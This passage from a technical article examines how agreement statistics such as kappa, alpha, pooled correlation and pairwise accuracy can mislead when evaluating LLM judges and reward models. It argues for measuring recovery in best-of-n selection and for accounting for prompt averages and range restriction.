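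In those cases kappa can mislead because it depends on how common each label is. Suppose two people check responses for dangerous advice, and each is independently wrong on 5 percent of responses, whether dangerous or harmless. Their raw agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent however common dangerous advice is. If half the responses are dangerous, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.81. If 5 percent are dangerous, each person flags 9.5 percent of responses, chance agreement rises to 82.8 percent and kappa falls to 0.45. At 1 percent dangerous, kappa is 0.14. The raters are equally accurate in all three cases, so a kappa of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.81 on another may reflect only a difference in how common the labels are.

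This also happens with Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that allows for any number of raters and can penalise large rating differences more than small ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-analysed human ratings of software documentation, including commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. For 85 messages, all six raters agreed on how well the message explained the reason for the change. Against those unanimous scores, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03 and GPT-5.5 an alpha of 0.04. He and colleagues attribute such low values to skewed scores. If nearly every message gets the same rating, chance agreement is so high that a few deviations bring alpha down to around zero. On another 34 messages, where the raters agreed on how well the message described the change itself, the same two models reached 0.81 and 0.74.

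Low values can therefore mean several things, and so can a large gap between raw agreement and a corrected coefficient. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7 percent raw agreement but an alpha of only 0.478 for MT-Bench's human judges, and concludes that raw agreement may mislead. That may be true, but with evenly split two-way choices, 82.7 percent agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.65, so either the labels were unevenly split or the two figures treat ties differently.

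### Taste and error

Collecting more labels per pair reduces the effect of labelling mistakes, but it doesn't remove differences in preference. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a short answer to a question and 40 percent prefer a long one. With enough labellers, the majority label will be "short". A reward model that always favours the short answer is then 100 percent accurate against majority labels and 60 percent accurate against individual people. Both figures are correct, but the first doesn't show that 40 percent of people would get the answer they like less.

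Zhang and colleagues read samples of divided pairs from their two datasets to find out why labellers disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 ones. In one example, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift; one response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Ambiguous prompts contributed in 20 and 22 percent of pairs respectively, and factual errors or garbled output in 14 and 24 percent. The samples were small, and the reasons are the researchers' own interpretations (their kappa with one another was just under 0.6), but mistakes alone don't explain most of these disagreements.

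Disagreements about summaries may be easier to resolve. Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so they could settle most of their differences. In the MT-Bench study, experts who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its reasoning. They called its judgment reasonable in 75 percent of cases but were willing to change their vote in only 34 percent, so many of them accepted the argument and still preferred the other answer. Discussion and persuasion both push people towards agreement, so these figures could overstate the share of disagreements that were mistakes.

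Ideally, a reward model would give two responses nearly equal scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 ratings. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's two scores differed by 1.57 points on average. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34. Training on every individual label instead of the combined ones did not solve the problem. Reward models that predict a distribution of ratings for each response can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike, and they were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

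Researchers can also score a judge against the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. If labellers split 60–40, a judge that predicts 60 percent for the majority choice then scores better than one that predicts 95 percent, although both pick the same winner. But even the full distribution can fail to show what people think if each person has to choose a single label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which one person may consider several ratings reasonable.

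Suppose 35 percent of raters mark a comment "toxic" and 65 percent mark it "not toxic". Each rater might think only one answer is defensible. Alternatively, 20 percent might accept only "toxic", 50 percent only "not toxic", and 30 percent either answer, splitting evenly when forced to choose. Both cases produce the same labels. But a moderator who removes any comment that at least 40 percent of people could reasonably call toxic should keep it in the first case, where 35 percent accept that label, and remove it in the second, where 50 percent do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable.

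Making raters choose a single answer can change which judge looks best. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected for agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse in later use than judges selected with their own method, which compares the sets of ratings that people and judges mark as reasonable. In one toxicity task, the judge ranked first by their method ranked second from last by agreement with forced choices. However, the datasets contained only forced choices from the human raters, so the researchers simulated the human sets under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that few people would accept a second answer, comparing label distributions worked nearly as well as their method. Their simplest recommendation is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. For existing data, they suggest asking raters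 for both a forced choice and all the ratings they consider reasonable on a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were nearly enough to match the full method.

A pair that divides a population evenly may still be perfectly predictable for each person in it. If half of all users always want short answers and half always want long ones, a reward model that sees only the text can match users' choices at most 50 percent of the time, while one that knows the user can reach 100 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one response meets a particular user's stated criteria and the other avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of response high marks for general quality, but on the user's own criteria the preferred responses averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 and the rejected ones less than 1.5. Without any information about the user, the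 best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72 to 76 percent of pairs, depending on the subject. That is well above chance, partly because personal criteria overlap with what most people want. The rejected responses also had slightly lower general quality, and Gemini-3-Flash had written all the responses, which may have given it an advantage.

### Scores above human agreement

GPT-4 matched the MT-Bench experts' votes 85 percent of the time with ties excluded, while two experts matched each other 81 percent of the time. The study gives a simple explanation for this gap, which need not mean that GPT-4 was the better judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Siding with the majority is therefore enough to beat human–human agreement, and a perfect predictor of the majority vote would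 usually do so by a wide margin. GPT-4's 85 percent is below the 90 percent rate at which individual votes matched the majority.

A fair comparison gives the human and the judge the same task. He and colleagues do this by holding out one rater at a time and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others. In a dataset on the readability of code, held-out humans had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the other raters, while the judge Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median human rating. The judge appears better only when its 0.28 is compared with the alpha of 0.23 among the human raters. Over all items, held-out humans had higher agreement than the best judge from the original study in all nine comparisons, though the difference was not statistically significant for readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall than those older judges.

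Selecting the items that people find most contentious distorts comparisons between judges and humans, and judges often seem to do well on such items. He and colleagues selected code summaries to which three people had given three different scores for content, so agreement among the humans was near zero. GPT-4-turbo reached an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median rating on these summaries. To test the effect of this selection, they put a human in the judge's place and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contentious. That human led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

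A model can predict the average human score much better than a typical human labeller does, even when both are compared in the same way. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, and had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, about five ratings each. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.583 with the average human score, while individual crowdworkers had an average alpha of 0.320 with the mean of the others. The researchers also read cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3, perhaps because the crowdworkers had little time or knowledge of the subject. This inspection provides separate evidence about quality, because a judge could also get a higher alpha by reproducing the mistakes most crowdworkers share.

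## Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

When judges and reward models give numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement with a correlation instead of counting correct pairs. They compute a single coefficient from the proxy scores and reference ratings of many responses to many prompts. The coefficient is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 if they have a perfect increasing linear relationship. This pooled correlation can be fairly high even for a judge that is almost useless at choosing between responses to the same prompt.

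### Prompt averages and remainders

Some prompts get better responses than others. A language model that answers "what is the capital of France?" four times will give four good answers, and the same model may give four bad ones when someone wants the page number of an obscure quotation. Scores and ratings therefore both split into an average for the prompt and a remainder for the particular response:

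score(x, i) = average score(x) + score remainder(x, i)

rating(x, i) = average rating(x) + rating remainder(x, i)

Here x is the prompt and i numbers the responses to it. The remainders for each prompt add up to zero, so they do not correlate with the averages, and the pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two others:

r_pooled = r_between × √(B_s × B_r) + r_within × √((1 − B_s) × (1 − B_r))

In this formula, r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between the two sets of remainders. B_s is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and B_r is the same share for ratings.

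Best-of-n uses only the remainders, because all the candidates share one prompt average.

Landesberg gives an example with four responses whose reference ratings are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, best-of-4 is a random draw with an expected rating of about 0.74. Such a judge can still have a high pooled correlation with the ratings. Suppose a second prompt has four responses with ratings exactly 0.5 lower, and the judge gives 80 to every response to the first prompt and 30 to every response to the second. The pooled correlation is then 0.94, although the scores can't be used to pick the best response to either prompt.

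Recovery measures the result of the selection directly:

recovery = (selected − random) / (best − random)

where each term is an average reference rating. It is 0 for random choice and 100 percent for perfect choice, and it can be negative. The judge in the example has a recovery of 0. In the earlier example about the blue sky, recovery was (4 − 3.75) / (6 − 3.75), or only 11 percent, even though the within-prompt correlation was 0.69.

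A related measure, top-choice accuracy, is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring response is also the best one. It treats all wrong choices alike, so it is most useful alongside recovery, which accounts for how much worse the chosen response is than the best one.

Pairwise accuracy can miss these losses too. Suppose one judge ranks the 0.90 response first but reverses the order of the other three, while another orders those three correctly but ranks the 0.90 response last. Both get three of the six pairs right. The first judge's recovery is 100 percent, but the second selects the 0.70 response and has a recovery of −27 percent, which is worse than choosing at random.

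### A judge on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg compared these statistics on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model with the same standing instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. Landesberg excluded a fifth, deliberately bad response from the main analysis.

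The judge's pooled correlation with the reference ratings was 0.47, but its within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0 percent (95 percent interval, 18.9 to 23.3). The judge's top choice was right for 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with about 25 percent for a random pick from four.

Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference ratings. With these shares in the formula above, the prompt averages account for about 0.41 of the pooled correlation of 0.47, and differences between responses to the same prompt account for 0.06. A judge with the same prompt averages but no information about which response was better would still have had a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one that also agreed perfectly with the reference within prompts would have reached only 0.63. Landesberg also proves that any pooled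 correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 100 percent.

Ties made the selection worse. The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave equal scores to 66.5 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. For 99 percent of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest score, so the choice between them was random. When the judge scored two responses differently, it agreed with the reference 67.6 percent of the time. Across all pairs, counting each tie as half right, agreement was 55.2 percent.

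Landesberg attributes much of this to the coarse scale, but 20 levels would be nearly enough if the judge spread its scores across them. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent. Real scores, however, bunch together. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, re-analysed a public sample of what appears to be the same data and found that the judge gave exactly 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 61 percent of the 480 labelled responses. Averaging repeated scores can break ties but may not improve accuracy much. When Landesberg averaged five scores for each response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

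The reference ratings in this benchmark are scores stored with the dataset, not new human ratings, and they probably came from a language model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a benchmark of 4,961 Arena prompts with what looks like the same set of five policies, where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. Sood reports the same source for the public sample, with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano as the judge.

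The stored scores may have come from a weaker judge than GPT-5, which Landesberg names as the judge in the main benchmark. In a separate trial on 40 prompts, GPT-5 reached a recovery of 79.8 percent when it scored responses one at a time. The split into averages and remainders does not depend on which model gave the scores, but the 21 percent figure is not good evidence of GPT-5's ability, and it doesn't measure agreement with people.

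### Five judges

Landesberg also tested five named judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

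The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. It still ranked the five judges correctly by recovery, so it had some use for comparing judges on the same data, but it could not show how much better than chance their selections would be. GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its similarity to the model that produced the reference labels, if that was an earlier GPT-5 model.

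Recovery was within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation in every row. To see why, suppose that scores and ratings are normally distributed within each prompt, with no ties. A response that scores one standard deviation above the prompt average then has an expected rating r_within standard deviations above average. In standard deviations, the highest-scoring response is expected to be as far above the average score as the highest-rated response is above the average rating. Selecting by score therefore achieves a fraction r_within of the possible gain in rating, whatever the number of candidates.

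Real data can depart far from that rule. In a test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 but a recovery of only 2 percent. Landesberg also ran a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n, with four fresh responses from a single policy for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini, again tested against GPT-5.2 labels, had a pooled correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2 percent. Twenty-four prompts are too few for a firm estimate, but these results are a good reason to measure recovery directly.

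The pooled and within-prompt correlations should be closer when prompt averages vary less. Landesberg checked this with 512 mathematics prompts from Frick and colleagues' collection, where the reference is a verified answer and only 30 percent of the variance in correctness lies between prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. The gap was smaller, but the judge was no better at finding correct answers, with a recovery of 30 percent.

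Rescaling the scores doesn't improve selection either, because it leaves the same response on top. Across the five judges, fitting a formula that turns higher scores into higher predicted ratings raised the pooled correlation by 23 percent on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. A formula that also used response length could reorder responses. It raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but reduced accuracy by 3.7 points on pairs the judges had scored differently.

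### Easy responses in the pool

When Landesberg put the deliberately bad response back into the analysis, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, agreement on separated pairs from 67.6 to 88.2 percent, and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The judge was no better at telling the four reasonable responses apart, and the figures rose because agreement was 98.2 percent on pairs that included the bad response.

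Easy cases can therefore inflate recovery too. Suppose the four responses with ratings of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, all tied for the judge's top score, are joined by a fifth with a rating of 0.05 that the judge scores lower. The expected rating of the selected response is still 0.74, but a random pick from the five averages only 0.60, so recovery rises from 0 to 47 percent even though a user would get the same responses as before. Recovery is informative only if the candidates in the test resemble those that the policy will produce.

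The public sample contains a small example of the same inflation. Sood matched 49 pairs of responses to the same prompts and found that the judge was right in 84.6 percent of the 26 pairs it did not tie, which Sood takes as support for using judges to compare responses. But 18 of those 26 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. The judge got all 18 right and four of the other eight, which is no better than chance. Eight pairs are too few to establish how good the judge is, but the 84.6 percent depends on the unhelpful responses. The judge also tied 12 of 14 pairs from nearly identical policies, but only 2 of 20 that included an unhelpful response.

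### Asking for a comparison

Ties discard a lot of information, and one remedy is to show the judge two responses and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery in a choice between two responses rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied even though the reference ratings differed. When the judge saw these responses side by side, it chose one in nearly every pair, and 78.5 percent of those choices were correct.

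That is a much larger gain than repeated scoring gave. Direct comparison may bring out differences that separate scores hide. The stored scores may also have come from a weaker model than the one that made the comparisons, in which case some of the gain comes from changing the judge. Of the 7,000 pairs, 500 included a deliberately bad response, which raises both recovery figures.

The results for best-of-4 were mixed. Landesberg combined the available comparisons into a ranking on 3,741 prompts, and recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent. However, almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A stricter trial collected all six and had the same judge score the four responses separately. Here comparisons did worse, for both judges:

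| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but pairwise judging evidently does not reliably fix best-of-n. Good results on pairs may not carry over to a choice among four outputs, so a developer considering pairwise judging needs to test it on the full set.

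### When responses to different prompts compete

When data filtering compares responses across all the prompts in a pool, the average quality of each prompt's responses also matters. If the aim is a set of good responses, a filter should prefer a mediocre response to an easy prompt over the best of four bad responses to a hard one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether a reward model does this.

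The HelpSteer experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, in which subtracting prompt averages lowered the human ratings of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, shows how the loss arises. To estimate each prompt's average, they had two small language models write six new responses each and scored all twelve. Subtracting the mean, a procedure called centring, replaced between 23 and 50 percent of the 454 responses that the filter kept. For the reward model with the largest loss, half of the kept set changed. The newcomers had an average rating of 2.65, and the responses they displaced had averaged 3.31. The total effect follows directly:

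0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33

Part of the loss may come from noise in the estimated averages. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred each score on that of one other response to the same prompt, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points. With three other responses, it was 0.14 to 0.21. They extrapolated that the loss would be 0.10 to 0.17 points with unlimited responses. That estimate depends on an assumed relationship between noise and loss, but it suggests that prompt averages contain useful information.

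Centring also gave worse results on other kinds of data. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, it lowered the share of kept responses that followed them by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of 500 news articles, it lowered the share of important content covered for five of the six reward models, though not always by a clear margin. For two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it led to drops of 0.10 and 0.22 points on the original helpfulness ratings.

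Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also worked out where the uncentred scores fell short of the best possible selection. If someone who knew the human ratings chose how many responses to keep from each prompt, but kept the reward model's order within prompts, the average rating of the kept set would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. In this pool, nearly all the possible improvement was in deciding which prompts to take responses from. No reward model could achieve all of that improvement, because each response had only one human rater, whose random errors can't be predicted.

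How much the prompt average matters depends on the pool. In the HelpSteer data used for this experiment, 26 percent of the variance in human ratings was between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, that share was close to zero, but 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the same six reward models' scores was still between prompts. In a pool like HelpSteer2, prompt averages are probably of little use to a filter and may lead it to favour some prompts without support from the human ratings.

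### Higher pairwise accuracy, worse data

The centring experiment altered scores after training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models that differed in what they learned about prompt averages. They started from two small Qwen3 models and trained them to predict human ratings on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. For each prompt, the average squared error of such a model splits into two terms:

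average squared error = within-prompt error + (average score − average rating)²

One group of models trained on both terms. A second group also had both, but with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third had only the within-prompt term. Each group had five training runs with matched random seeds. The researchers then used the models to keep the top 30 percent of responses to 1,123 new prompts. These are the results for the larger size, with 1.7 billion parameters:

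| Training target for the prompt average | Pairwise accuracy | Average human rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Shuffled | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |

Selecting responses at random would have given a mean rating of 2.85, and selecting them by the human ratings would have given 3.81. The models trained without a target for the prompt average had the highest pairwise accuracy, but people rated the responses they selected 0.118 points lower than those selected by the correctly trained models (interval 0.072 to 0.160). The difference had the same sign for all five seeds. The smaller models (0.6 billion parameters) showed the same reversal, with a gap of 0.095 points.

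The gap in accuracy is less than one percentage point, so these runs are weak evidence that ignoring prompt averages improves ranking, but stronger evidence that a developer who chose by pairwise accuracy would have picked the wrong model for filtering. The reversal did not recur when the researchers trained on pairs from HelpSteer2. In that experiment, the correctly trained 1.7-billion-parameter models were more accurate than those without a target for the average (68.1 against 65.0 percent) and selected better responses. Models with the standard Bradley–Terry objective were 66.8 percent accurate, but their selected responses had the lowest average rating of the four, 3.04 compared with 3.14 to 3.22 for the others.

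A developer choosing among existing reward models may benefit only modestly from comparing them by the quality of the responses they keep instead of by pairwise accuracy. Across nine scorers, this gained 0.04 points on held-out prompts, and the gain vanished after the researchers removed 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Such prompts contribute nothing to pairwise accuracy, but a filter must still keep or reject their responses. It's also unclear how much the next stage of training benefits from better selection. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data filtered with raw and with centred scores, and two model judges found no difference between the results.

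The share of responses that pass a fixed cut-off can also change with the data. For five of the six reward models, a cut-off that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent in HelpSteer2. Someone who filters this way needs to check both how good the accepted responses are and how many there are.

### Ranking whole models

Developers also use proxy scores to compare language models. If all the models answer the same prompts, each prompt's average score adds equally to every model's total and cancels out of the comparison. A judge's errors on individual responses also largely cancel if they are independent. If their standard deviation is 0.2, their average over 5,000 prompts has a standard error of less than 0.003. A judge can therefore be poor at picking the best of four responses to a prompt and still rank models well.

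Averaging over prompts does not remove an error that favours one model. If a judge overrates long answers, the model that writes the longest answers keeps its advantage however many prompts there are. Landesberg and Narayan addressed this by collecting reference labels for a small sample and using them to convert judge scores and response lengths into predicted labels. With labels for 5 percent of the data, the corrected averages put pairs of policies in the right order 99 percent of the time, and the average across all the settings they tried was 94 percent. The reference labels again came from GPT-5, and four of the ten pairs among the five policies were easy to order because they included the deliberately unhelpful one.

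A correction learned from one policy also worked for three others, but for the unhelpful policy the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few reference labels for each new model can reveal an error like this. The confidence interval around a raw judge average doesn't account for such errors, since it reflects only the number of prompts. In 50 repeated runs, these 95 percent intervals never contained the true average.

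Pooled correlation is at best indirect evidence for comparing models, although Landesberg suggests it is often appropriate for this purpose. Much of the correlation may come from prompt averages, which cancel when the models answer the same prompts. Comparing the models' average scores with their average reference ratings is a better check. If the models answer different prompts, the prompt averages no longer cancel. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five models to different mixes of prompts twenty times, and for some reward models the ranking changed in as many as 12 of the 20 assignments. Centring the scores did not reliably correct the rankings.

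| Choice | Effect of a constant added to all of one prompt's scores | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best of n responses to one prompt | None | Recovery and top-choice accuracy on realistic candidates, with within-prompt correlation and tie rates to explain them |
| Top share of a pool across prompts | Changes which responses the filter keeps | Average reference rating of the kept set, compared with random and best possible selection |
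| All responses above a fixed score | Changes how many pass and which ones | Acceptance rate and average reference rating on the data to be filtered |
| Better of two models, same prompts | None | Agreement between average scores and average reference ratings, with a check for bias towards each model |
| Better of two models, different prompts | Can change the ranking | The same, after giving both models a common set of prompts |

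## What picking the highest score does to the statistics

Many teams check selected outputs without measuring recovery. They use more familiar statistics, such as the proxy score's average, its correlation with human ratings, or its accuracy on the best few candidates. Selection changes all of these figures, even if the reward model stays the same. An idealised example shows by how much.

Suppose that the proxy score and the true quality of responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and all prompts have the same average, so differences between prompts play no part. For two responses drawn at random, the one with the higher score is the better one with probability

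accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

which for r = 0.5 is 1/2 + 1/6, or 66.7 percent. (Viola notes that without ties, twice the accuracy minus one is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Here it is 0.33.) GPT-4o's accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes was similar, although some of its mismatches came from the voters. Now apply best-of-16 to each prompt.

### The winner's score and the winner's quality

The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winner's proxy score is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. To find its quality, write

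quality = 0.5 × score + remainder

In a joint normal distribution, the remainder averages zero at every score and has a variance of 0.75. Best-of-16 selects on the score alone, so the remainder still averages zero among the winners, and the winners' average quality is 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88. Recovery is 50 percent, equal to the correlation, as in the earlier normal example. Individual winners vary enough that about one in six is worse than an average response.

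This is regression to the mean. Economists call a version of it in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Splitting the winner's score into quality and noise shows the overestimate. If the score is 0.5 × quality plus noise, quality accounts for 0.44 of the winner's 1.77 points and noise for the other 1.32, so three quarters of the winner's lead is error.

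Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use the same model, with the score equal to quality plus independent normal noise. The share of a high score's lead that reflects real quality is then r², and they plot it against pairwise accuracy A using a numerical solution. Combining r² with the accuracy formula above also gives an exact expression:

real share of the lead = sin²(π(A − 1/2))

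The share of a selected response's score advantage that reflects real quality can be estimated from the reward model's pairwise accuracy, using a formula that assumes errors are normally distributed and equally large at every level of quality. The expected share is 25 percent at 66.7 percent accuracy, 50 percent at 75 percent and about 90 percent at 90 percent. Wen and colleagues tested the relationship by using one reward model in place of human judgment and training others to match it, and some results were far from the formula's predictions. Errors among top-scoring responses can be much larger than the formula assumes.

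James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate still averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed. Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. In the best-of-16 example, this means halving every score, which correctly predicts a quality of 0.88 for the winner. If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking them corrects the forecast without changing which response wins.

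### Correlation among the winners

Suppose a team collects the winners from thousands of prompts, asks people to rate them, and correlates the ratings with the proxy scores. If the ratings measure quality perfectly, the correlation will be about 0.30, not 0.50.

The drop comes from the narrower range of scores. Scores of ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1, but the winners all have high scores, with a standard deviation of only 0.54. The part of quality that the score doesn't predict varies as much as before, with a variance of 0.75. If u is the standard deviation of scores among the winners divided by the standard deviation among all candidates, the correlation among the winners is

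r_winners = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.543, the numerator is 0.272 and the denominator 0.908, which gives 0.30.

Psychologists call this range restriction. Karl Pearson derived the formula in 1903, and Robert Thorndike made it standard in personnel testing. Thorndike's *Personnel Selection* (1949) gives an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 candidates to pilot training regardless of their test results. The correlation between the combined test score and success in training was 0.64 in the whole group. Among the 136 who would have met the later entry standard, it was 0.18, so someone who saw only their results might have discarded a very useful test.

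A low correlation among selected outputs is therefore not evidence that the selection failed. In the example, the winners are 0.88 standard deviations better than random responses, and the correlation among them is 0.30 because the selection has already used up much of the variation in scores. Selecting more strongly increases the gain and lowers the correlation further:

| Candidates per prompt | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Correlation among winners | Accuracy between top two |
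|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 61% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 56% |

The formula also works in reverse:

r = r_winners / √(r_winners² + u²(1 − r_winners²))

This is convenient for best-of-n because the reward model has already scored all the candidates, so calculating u requires no new scores. A team with human ratings for only the winners could recover the original 0.5 from the observed 0.30. But the correction assumes that the relationship between score and quality is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If the reward model makes larger errors at the top of its range, the corrected figure will not describe the candidates as a whole. The team can avoid relying on that assumption by also rating a random sample of unselected candidates. Real prompts also differ in their averages, so the team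 should subtract each prompt's average score before computing u. Even then, the correlation among winners will include some differences between prompts.

### The top two candidates

The last column of the table gives the accuracy on the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt. The average gap in score is 1.13 standard deviations between two random responses, but only 0.48 between the top two of 16. The expected difference in quality is half the score gap, or about 0.24, and the actual difference varies around the expected one with a standard deviation of √1.5 = 1.22. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability that the higher-scoring response is also the better one is about 58 percent.

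The same reward model is 67 percent accurate on random pairs and 58 percent accurate on the top two candidates, the pair that decides the selection. The winner is better than a randomly chosen loser about 76 percent of the time. Choosing the runner-up instead of the winner would lower quality by only 0.24 standard deviations on average. Most of the gain from selection comes from rejecting the many weaker candidates.

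### The same correlation, different gains

A good correlation before selection is a poor guide to how much selection will gain, because the gain also depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell showed that the number of candidates matters in hiring in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests in Selection* (1939), which contains tables based on the same normal model. Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well, and a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. If an employer hires the top 90 percent of applicants by test score, 54 percent of those hired will do well, barely more than the 50 percent expected without the test. The figure rises to 67 percent if the employer hires the top half, and to 84 percent if the employer hires only the top tenth.

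Hubert Brogden put the gain in money in *When Testing Pays Off* (1949). Leaving out the cost of testing, the average gain per person hired is

gain = r × (standard deviation of performance) × (average standardised test score of those hired)

For best-of-16, the last term is 1.77. If the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, a correlation of 0.5 yields a gain of 1.3 points. If the policy writes nearly the same answer every time and the standard deviation is 0.2, the same correlation yields 0.18 points. A better reward model can also yield a smaller gain than a worse one if it has fewer candidates. A correlation of 0.8 with two candidates gives a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.5 with four gives 0.51.

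For best-of-n, the r in Brogden's formula has to be the within-prompt correlation, not the usually higher pooled one.

### Why a score cannot grade its own selections

The rise in the proxy score measures the strength of the selection, not whether the outputs got better. The highest-scoring of 16 responses scores, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the correlation between score and quality. If the reward model gave each response a random number, the winner's average score would still be 1.77, and its average quality would be 0.

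A second score helps evaluate the winners only if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and the two have a correlation of r₁₂ with each other. Selecting by the first score raises the average second score by r₁₂ × 1.77 standard deviations. Among ordinary responses, a difference of one standard deviation in quality goes with a difference of 0.5 standard deviations in the second score, so an analyst would double the rise to estimate the gain in quality.

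If the errors of the two scores are unrelated, the correlation between the scores, r₁₂, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second score rises by 0.44, and doubling that gives the correct gain of 0.88. If the two scores share many errors and r₁₂ is 0.75, the second score rises by 1.32 and the estimated gain is 2.65, three times the real gain. In general, the estimate is too large by a factor of r₁₂ / (r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two scores with quality. The factor is four when the gain is estimated from the selecting score itself. Two reward models trained on the same human ratings, or built from the same language model, are likely to share errors, so the second model's scores for the first one's selections will probably be too high.

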